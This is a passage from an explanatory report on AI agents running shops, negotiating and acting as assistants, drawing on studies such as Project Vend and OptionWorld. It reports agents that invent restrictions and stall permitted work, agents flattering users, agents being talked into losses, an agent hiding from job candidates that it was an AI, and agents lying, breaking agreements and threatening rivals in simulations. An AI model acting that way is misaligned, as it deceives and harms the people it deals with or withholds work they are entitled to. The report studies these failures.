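The main remedy is therefore to split the work between a program and the model. In the shop, the program would read the delivery date, membership and price, apply the decision tree, and block any payment above $200 until a supervisor approves it. The model would do what the program can't, which is to decide whether a message in an old chat amounts to a promise, whether the customer is describing a fault, and how to word the reply.

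This deals with three of the four errors fairly directly. The program can block any offer until the old chats have been searched. It always applies the rules in the same order, and it can rerun the whole tree whenever a fact changes, so an earlier offer of store credit doesn't affect the new result. Misreading is still possible because the model has to interpret what people wrote.

If the program takes over nine of twelve decisions and the model gets each of the other three right 95% of the time, the whole case succeeds 86% of the time instead of 54%. That may be optimistic, since the decisions left to the model are the unclear ones. If the model gets each of those three right 85% of the time, the whole case succeeds 61% of the time.

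CXBench shows how narrow the benefit of enforcing a sequence in software can be. In its standard setup, agents can't submit anything themselves, and the software submits a draft only after the customer has confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 was free to submit directly, its pass rate on both marks fell from 20.83% to 0.83%, but most of that drop came from checks that penalise direct submission itself. Without those checks, the rate was 18.33%, and the difference from 20.83% could easily be due to chance. The software ensured that confirmation came before submission, but it didn't make the agent any better at giving the required disclosures.

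Sinha and colleagues also point out that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that an agent can still fail to call the right program at the right moment. The shop can avoid the second problem by running the program first and having it call the model when something needs interpreting.

The larger problem arises when a case doesn't fit the decision tree. Suppose a member of staff made the promise by phone. The program finds nothing in writing, moves on to the loyalty rule and offers store credit. Or suppose the manufacturer has recalled the machine, and the policy doesn't mention recalls. An agent that reads the whole case might notice something unusual, but the program applies the nearest branch without warning.

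The tree therefore needs an exit for cases that don't fit, and the model or a person has to recognise them. Imagine that 100 of 1,000 cases don't fit and the model spots 80 of them. The program then wrongly decides the other 20. If the model also flags 5% of the ordinary cases, staff receive 125 cases, 45 of which the program could have decided. Making the model more cautious reduces the wrong decisions but gives staff more work.

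Somebody also has to write the branches and keep them up to date. The delivery company's program for damaged parcels needed repeated correction, and it beat a model without rules on one set of cases but not on another. An organisation can find out which works better only by trying both on its own cases, including some its rules don't cover.

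## Why agents produce competent work that lacks taste

After the shop's program settles the espresso customer's refund, the agent still has to write to her. Agents usually write an acceptable letter, but often not one an experienced manager would pick.

### What counts as taste

Taste is the ability to rank acceptable options as a skilled practitioner or the intended audience would, which includes knowing what to leave out. The best letter to this customer may be four sentences long and never mention the 30-day limit, even though the agent had to check it. Checklists rarely cover what to leave out, because they mostly list what has to be present.

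Some rankings are only preferences. For example, nobody is wrong to prefer blue posters to green ones. There is more reason to call a ranking taste if experts who judge separately agree on it, or if later results support it.

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) has experts compare two works made for the same brief and counts the majority's choice as the right answer. It doesn't use popularity as the standard, since a post that makes people angry can attract plenty of readers. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes decision points from real tasks, asks a model to choose between two next steps, and judges the choice by which step led to the better outcome.

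Expert writers agree about which writing is better more often than general readers do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes and 516 general readers with degrees to compare pairs of short literary passages. Agreement on which passage was better written, measured by kappa (0 is no more than chance, 1 is complete agreement), was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. Two experts therefore made the same choice roughly three-quarters of the time, and two general readers about 55% of the time.

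By this measure, the experts share a standard of good prose and general readers mostly don't. But the experts' agreement could also be a fashion they picked up in similar courses. Later results can help in judging code and research, but they can't show which passage was better.

### The pull towards the typical

Language models learn from a great deal of excellent writing, so it is odd that they so often choose the ordinary option. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this partly to the people who rate their answers. A model that has only learned to continue text is called a base model. Developers then collect people's ratings of answers and train the model to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward has two main parts:

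r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer and r_true is how good the answer really is. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model would give that answer, used as a measure of how typical it is. α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and ε is noise.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public dataset. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair, both responding to the same request, to be equally correct, but they still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even when two answers are equally correct, though, the more typical one may be easier to follow, which is a good reason to prefer it, so α probably includes some real quality as well as bias.

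Training then amplifies the preference. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from the base model, and β is the strength of that penalty. The best the model can do under this arrangement is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the first factor distinguishes them. γ is above 1 whenever α is positive, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

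Suppose that three openings for the letter would earn the same r_true, and that the base model would write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With invented values of γ, the shares change as follows:

| Opening | Base model | γ = 3 | γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises for any inconvenience | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Thanks her for eleven years of custom | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Starts with the refund | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |

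A rater who knows nothing about the customer may well find the three openings equally good, but the manager, who knows her, might strongly prefer the second, which the trained model now rarely writes.

Other research points to this stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences then reduced it. But raters may not be the only cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to training models to follow instructions. After this training, a model can describe a range of possible answers but doesn't draw from that range when it gives a single one.

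A user can ask a model for a range of answers if it can still describe that range. In one example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, in which the coffee goes to the police because it "got mugged". *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for five answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

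Requesting jokes as a list made them much more varied, and requesting probabilities as well added little. People rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, those from a plain list scored 2.93, and those from a list with probabilities scored 3.01. For poems, the corresponding scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities added more than the list did.

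So training hides much of the variety without destroying it. A manager who asks for five letters will probably get some that differ from the usual one, but somebody still needs taste to choose among them.

### How alike the answers are

If the typicality argument is right, a model will repeat itself, and models trained in similar ways will resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 70 models with 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. Software then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were. The maximum score is 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

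When a model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a range of phone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers to one request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original experiment did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains,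 but less than the first comparison suggests.

Nobody knows how people would score. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models do.

In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time included a river, compared with 90.2% in the data from Jiang's team. The models and the wording of the request both differed, so this is weak evidence of improvement. Across twelve topics, telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

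The most common opening for a letter might also be the best one for a customer who reads only that letter, so sameness isn't always poor taste. But a letter's effect depends partly on what other companies send. "We value your loyalty" means little to somebody who reads it every week. Names in fiction have a similar problem. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Google's Gemma models favour the name Elara, and other models favour Elias. Elara is a good name, but it loses its effect when a reader keeps finding it in different stories.

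Some evidence also links predictability to lower quality in fiction. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares how models and professional writers continue a story. The writers' versions had two to four times as much entropy, a measure of how hard text is to predict. The gap was wider for models that had been through preference training and similar steps. It also correlated strongly with writing quality, though this doesn't prove that predictability made the stories worse.

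Automatic graders are little help with close choices. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and compared them with scores from reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. The scores matched the human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or people disagreed about them. Those are the cases where an agent needs taste, and a grader that gives very different scores to two equally good answers teaches the model to produce only one of them.

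### Finish and originality in design

Design briefs leave the appearance open, so a designer has to decide both the idea and how to draw it. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other work. Six image models each produced one design per brief. An AI judge scored these designs and the originals on five qualities, without being told which were which.

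All six models scored below the award winners on creative originality, for posters and the other categories, but did relatively well on visual presentation. One model, ArtArk, had a higher average overall score than the award winners. That result may be unreliable because the test's code is published under ArtArk's name and a single AI judge gave all the scores. The finding on originality is more credible because it applies to ArtArk too.

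AI models can be very poor judges of design. In *TASTE* (2026), five professional designers compared pairs of AI-generated designs. Six freely downloadable models agreed with the designers' majority 51 to 54% of the time, little better than chance. Their verdicts often depended on which picture came first. Agreement rose to 55 to 66% when counting only verdicts that stayed the same after the pictures were swapped.

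*AUV-Bench* (2026) found that the strongest models' ratings of app and website designs agree moderately with those of professional designers. The models are worse at using that judgement when they design, and the interfaces they made from a written request scored only 2.78 to 3.18 out of 5. Some of these models beat their competitors in almost 80% of comparisons, so a model can lead a ranking and still produce mediocre designs.

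These models produced single images or interfaces. An agent that builds a whole website makes hundreds of design choices and often keeps the first acceptable option for each.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers also choose between acceptable options. Two versions of a function can return identical results while one is much easier to read, extend and repair.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read one attempt for each of 15 tasks, and none was good enough to add to the project unchanged.

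Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and two had other problems such as long-winded or fragile code. One also had a fault in its basic function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work could still have saved time.

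Much of this isn't a matter of taste, because a project can write down its rules on documentation and formatting, and agents follow short written rules fairly well. But one of the tasks involved a choice that such rules don't cover. The agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that it never splits an emoji in half. The human programmer called an existing function to count the characters, while the agent wrote a new helper function to find them all, adding code that somebody will have to maintain. A rule to reuse existing functions would help, but a programmer still has to judge when reuse makes the code simpler.

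METR (2026) ran a larger comparison, in which four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) to those projects. Five models had written the patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems. All the patches in the main comparison had passed the automatic tests, and the reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

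The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose patches were approved on 34% of tasks would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

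Experts also disagree about the last details. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, though their own projects had once accepted all of them. They still judged about 85% of these patches to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, so they seem to share a broad standard but differ in some personal preferences.

The maintainers rejected some AI patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others only because the code was poor quality. METR found that most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and that GPT-5 was substantially weaker in that area than Anthropic's models.

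The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The gap is better evidence that the tests are a poor measure of whether a maintainer would want the code.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

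Choosing what to investigate is one of the few kinds of taste that can be checked against later results. Experts have rated language models' research ideas as more novel than people's, but a promising idea may fail when somebody tries it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about prompting language models. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from a human expert (19 projects) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 projects), without revealing its source.

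The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiment but not the method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the finished work, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their scores, out of 10, with those that reviewers had given the written ideas.

| Quality | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
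|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

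This is partly because reviewers of a written idea tended to assume the method would work. Once reviewers had results, they could see when it barely improved on a simpler approach, cost too much to run, or had been compared only with weak alternatives. The AI ideas also had less realistic resource requirements. Six of them involved recruiting people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusion.

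The experts' ratings of ideas on paper were mostly weak predictors of how the projects turned out, and among AI ideas, the ones they rated more exciting tended to do worse. An agent trained to please such reviewers could learn to write exciting proposals without getting any better at choosing what to study.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, but *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models in a different way. It gave them research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the papers that researchers cited, and 18% in matching the researchers' ideas. They took up the same problems and methods as the researchers, but rarely proposed the specific approaches that the researchers pursued.

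A low match doesn't show that the proposals were bad, because researchers follow fashions and an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count as a miss. The models chose sensible topics but didn't develop them into specific plans, which fits the wider pattern of competent but generic work.

### Training on one writer's work

The best evidence that models can write with taste comes from the second half of Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. Human experts and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They all received the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage.

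The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o by training a separate version further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage over the human one. The figures for prompted models follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
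| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Experts mostly rejected the prompted models' prose, while general readers slightly preferred it. In a quiz by *The New York Times* with more than 86,000 readers, 54% also preferred AI passages. Whether the models lacked taste therefore depends on whose ranking counts. The experts' verdict may matter more to a publisher of literary fiction, while general readers are the better guide for a shop writing to its customers. But the general readers agreed so little with one another that the shop would have hardly any common standard to meet.

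Fine-tuning also changed the experts' verdict and removed many signs of machine writing. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. With prompted models, experts were less likely to choose passages that the detector scored as more AI-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer had a measurable influence.

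This fits the typicality account. Fine-tuning changes π_ref in the formula, so the most likely sentence becomes one typical of Han Kang instead of one typical of everybody. The model could evidently produce prose that experts like, but twenty samples in the prompt hadn't been enough to make it do so, even though examples usually help an agent see what somebody wants.

But the researchers set the standard for the model by picking prize-winning authors to imitate, and their instructions said what would happen in each passage. The model had to find the words, which takes skill, but it did not have to decide whether the scene was worth writing or what to leave out of the story. The comparison was fair because the human writers had the same instructions, but it tested only part of what a writer does. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which may not be how they write best.

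The experiment can't show whether fine-tuning stops a model's passages from sounding alike either, because each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage. Fifty passages from the same model might all have the same rhythm and kind of ending.

Imitating a well-chosen standard would still be enough for a lot of work. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, so the kitchenware shop could afford to train an agent on its manager's letters. Those letters contain far less text than a novelist's complete works, and someone would first have to pick out the good ones. The agent might then write the refund letter much as the manager would. It would have less to imitate if a customer wrote that her husband had died and she no longer needed a machine that makes two cups, and the manager had never answered a letter like that.

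## How agents mishandle dealings with people

When an agent writes a refund letter to someone who has been a customer for eleven years, it takes over a relationship it had no part in. The customer may remember the employee who once replaced a broken order. She may also have aims she doesn't state, such as using the money to buy a smaller machine. The agent's reply affects whether she buys again and what she tells her friends. Another customer may lie about having been promised a refund. If staff did make a promise, it limits what the shop can decently do, even where its rules would allow something else.

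An agent can damage a relationship even when its reply is polite and its database entry is correct. Agents in the evidence repeatedly make two kinds of mistake. They give way to whoever is talking to them, and they hold back from contacting people even when nobody has told them not to.

### Concessions that cost more later

Economists analyse continuing relationships as repeated games, in which the same parties meet again and remember what happened. Suppose an agent runs an office shop that buys a box of chocolates for $8 and sells it for $12. A regular customer says he will leave unless he can pay $9, and he means it. If only today's sale mattered, the agent should agree, because the shop would make $1 instead of nothing.

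But the customer learns from the answer. Suppose that after one concession he asks for the same price every week and gets it, and that after each purchase there is a 90% chance that he returns the next week. If m is the profit at full price, d the discount and δ the chance of another visit, conceding earns an expected total of

(m − d) / (1 − δ) = (4 − 3) / (1 − 0.9) = $10

If the agent refuses, the customer may never return. Let r be the chance that he comes back the following week and pays full price from then on. Refusing then earns

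r × m / (1 − δ) = r × 4 / (1 − 0.9) = $40 × r

Refusing is better if r is above 25%. If r is 60%, refusing earns $24 instead of $10, even though the shop loses today's sale. If word spreads and ten other regulars who used to pay full price get the discount, the concession costs the shop another $30 a week.

The same reasoning can favour generosity. Suppose the espresso customer brings the kitchenware shop $60 of profit a year. If the shop keeps its promise, she has a 90% chance of staying each year, and the shop can expect $540 in future profit from her. If it breaks the promise, the chance that she buys again next year falls to 20%, and the expected profit falls to $120. Keeping the promise therefore adds $420 in expected profit, which is more than the refund.

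The two cases differ in how a refusal affects the customer and in what the customer learns from a concession. Neither of these differences appears in the shop's database, and the agent sees only a request and, if it agrees, a message of thanks.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let an agent run a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, managed a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had instructions to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

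Claudius's customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked it into giving out many discount codes. Other customers then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Selling other metal cubes for less than it had paid caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When an employee pointed out that almost everyone who got the 25% staff discount was staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

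Some of Claudius's mistakes were concessions, but it also failed to recognise a good deal. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to bear the request in mind. It wasn't simply unable to say no, since it refused orders for sensitive items.

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) follow-up reports that Claudius now had software for tracking customers, could always see what each item had cost, and could collect payment before ordering. It also had a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

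The manager doesn't seem to deserve much of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some of the generosity had therefore only shifted to refunds, which, unlike discounts, leave the shop no revenue. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots.

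A fixed procedure helped more. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, so it charged higher prices and gave more realistic delivery estimates. Clearer instructions also reduced unwise discounts. But the customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, and the models, tools and instructions had all changed, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

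Claudius remained easy to fool about who had authority. During a vote on a name for the new manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir was now the chief executive, and the organisers had to intervene. Reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* who tried the system also manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

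Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This explanation is consistent with the discounts, but nobody tested it by running the shop with a model trained differently.

### A shop and a café in 2026

Andon Labs then gave agents more responsibility. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude, advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff.

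In August, Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported that Luna had dismissed an employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the policy that it had written itself, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, recounts. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* gives the order of events:

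1. A member of Andon's staff prompted the agent to review the forgotten employee handbook.
2. The agent recommended a formal warning.
3. The staff member told it that the employee had already received warnings.
4. After further prompting, the agent agreed to the dismissal.

Andon Labs calls this the first known dismissal by a language model acting as a manager. The case suggests that an agent can lose track of a working relationship, since a human manager who had written the policy would probably have noticed the lateness long before the seventeenth time. It is weak evidence that such managers are harsh, because a person supplied the rule, the history and much of the pressure.

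The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, thinks lenient management and poor commercial judgement may both have contributed. New shops also spend heavily on stock and fittings, so the fall doesn't measure what leniency cost.

*The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a post on LobsterBlog, which is apparently written by an AI agent, gives more detailed figures in its summary of research by Andon Labs. It reports that Luna excused all 27 late arrivals without a warning. Luna and Mona, an agent that managed a café in Stockholm, also approved every request for time off, including seven made at less than 48 hours' notice that left the store closed. In test scenarios that set an employee's interests against the business's, the model GLM 5.2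 sided with the employee 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. If these figures are right, leniency depends heavily on which model a company uses.

*Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* (Nova News) relays one barista's account of working for Mona, the AI that runs a café in Stockholm. He told the news agency AFP that the pay was good, but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself.

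Luna didn't tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon's announcement. Hiding this may help an agent hire someone, but an employee who finds out later has a reason to distrust the manager.

### Awkward customers in a controlled test

Anthropic's employees enjoyed tricking Claudius, so Project Vend doesn't show how an agent would do with ordinary customers. Most tests instead use simulated customers who are too cooperative. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched for simulated customers that agents handle badly. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a customer's manner and kept the versions that made the agent fail more often.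 They used checks to remove conversations in which the customer had changed the goal or made the task impossible.

Xie and colleagues looked for customers who cause agents trouble. With these customers, GPT-5.4's average success fell from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecoms support, but only from 78.4% to 71.6% in retail. Across seven agents and four kinds of task, success fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 points. The tasks remained possible, so an agent's success depends partly on who asks. The figures don't measure how common troublesome customers are, and a shop should expect average success somewhere between the higher and lower rates.

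### Agreeing with the person in the conversation

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. It can be harmful even when no money is involved, because people ask models for advice about their quarrels with others.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* later published. The 2025 version tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving somebody. Some questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in about half of the cases where the forum had blamed the writer. The forum may have misjudged some of these disputes, but it is unlikely to have wrongly blamed the writer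 that often.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

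A shopkeeper who treats customers badly eventually loses them, which can correct the behaviour. A flattering adviser doesn't face this correction, because people prefer flattery and come back. Part of the harm falls on people outside the conversation, such as a friend who is owed an apology and never gets one. A company that judged its agent by return visits would miss this harm and think the agent was doing well.

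In the refund case, the equivalent is an agent that tells the customer she is right to be angry with the shop's staff, even though it was their promise that entitles her to the money. The reply might please her but annoy the employee who has to serve her next time.

### Negotiating on somebody's behalf

An agent that negotiates has to resist the other side without driving it away. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for competing businesses. Under ideal search conditions, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. In harder conditions they did much worse, and all the models tended to accept the first offer they received. As a result, responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Buyers that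 behave this way give sellers more reason to answer quickly than to improve what they sell.

The models in that study date from 2025. In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000, so they could bargain well enough to reach agreements that people would honour. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others. Those people got better deals, and the others didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. This suggests that agents bargain better as their general ability improves, though the improvement would help only one side if the other had an older agent.

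Project Deal took place among colleagues who would see one another at work the next day. Agents can be far less considerate when they compete for money in a simulation. Reece (2026) quotes an account of an experiment by Andon Labs in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

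Suppose each machine could have sold 100 bottles a week at the agreed price. Sol would have made $65 a week, or $195 over three weeks. By undercutting its rivals, it might have sold all 300 bottles in the first week and made $192, but they would then have cut their prices too. An agent that expected to deal with the same rivals for more than three weeks therefore had a commercial reason to keep its word. Price-fixing is usually illegal, and Sol's customers gained when it broke the agreement. But an agent that breaks its word to a lawful supplier may be unable to find a supplier the following year.

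Claude Opus 5 made more money in Andon's simulation than any other model Andon had tested. It also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds, according to Andon's summary, which Gizmodo quotes. A year earlier, Claudius had given refunds too freely. Agents are therefore not lenient by nature, and making them tougher doesn't by itself teach them when to be generous, for example to the espresso customer.

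### Sixty days as a personal assistant

A shop or a market tests how agents behave when somebody approaches them. A personal assistant also has to notice that something needs settling, contact the right people and keep following up until they respond. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 matters to notice and settle. The 192 matters concern housing, work, independent living and family.

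The agent receives broad responsibilities but no list of the matters it must handle. New events, records and replies arrive each day, and the agent can compare records, save notes, contact people, ask for approval and carry out authorised steps. In one case, a bank receipt shows that the user has paid an insurance premium, but the insurer later lists it as unpaid. The user lets the agent consult the bank and the insurer but must confirm any final commitment. The agent has until day 37 to take protective action.

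A matter counts as settled only if a reply confirms that the agent resolved it or preserved a choice that the user would otherwise have lost. Six agents went through every world three times, making 144 runs in total. Language models scored the records without being told which agent had produced them, and human reviewers also examined every run. The table shows how far the agents got, on average, with the 192 matters.

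| Agent | Understood the problem in time, with evidence | Took an accepted action | Settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in Codex | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek understood almost the same share of problems in time, but Astra resolved many more. In one case, both noticed that two records conflicted on the requirements for a worker's weekly availability. Astra got permission and asked the record holder for a correction, while DeepSeek saved a note and waited for that person to become available. Astra ran in a different harness from the other five models, which may explain part of its lead.

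Each of the 192 matters could be settled. At least one of the five agents that shared a harness settled 168 of them in one of its runs, and the researchers confirmed that the remaining 24 could each be settled separately. Settling all of them together is harder because the agent has limited inspections and actions each day.

### What stopped the agents

Lack of information explains only some of the failures. In 1,038 of 2,096 failures (49.5%), the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. It could have lost them by the time it had to act, so Zhang and colleagues also checked the input the model received at its last opportunity. Among the runs where they had saved this input, all from the five agents that shared a harness, the input still contained the facts in 35.5% of failures.

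The researchers sorted 1,936 failures by their main problem, excluding those explained by the simulation's normal limits. Missing or unconnected information accounted for 30.2%. In 21.3%, the agent failed to take an available action or to adjust one that hadn't worked, and in 18.9% it imposed a restriction on itself that wasn't part of the task. Another 21.3% couldn't be classified because there was too little evidence.

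Qwen put off retrying a request because of a restriction it had imposed on itself. On day 19, it asked for a rent review and was refused on the grounds that its evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to retry once that record arrived. On day 24, it reported that it wasn't retrying because the record hadn't come, although nobody had ever asked for one. After saving the guess in a note, Qwen treated it as a rule, much as an agent's early assumption in a conversation can persist in its later answers.

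Agents also confused a ban on making commitments with a ban on asking questions. To test the effect of this mistake, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max a false note forbidding contact, in one situation from each of six worlds. The model made a permitted enquiry in only 5 of 60 attempts, and in 8 after they reworded the note without changing its meaning. When they corrected the note to say that the model could ask but not commit, it enquired in all 60. The correction didn't lead it to ignore real bans, since it never tried to make contact in 360 further trials where contact was forbidden.

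The researchers wrote that note themselves, so the experiment shows how much damage a false rule can do but not how often agents invent one. Even with the false note in place, enquiries also resumed when the researchers reordered the records and stated that a temporary wait was over.

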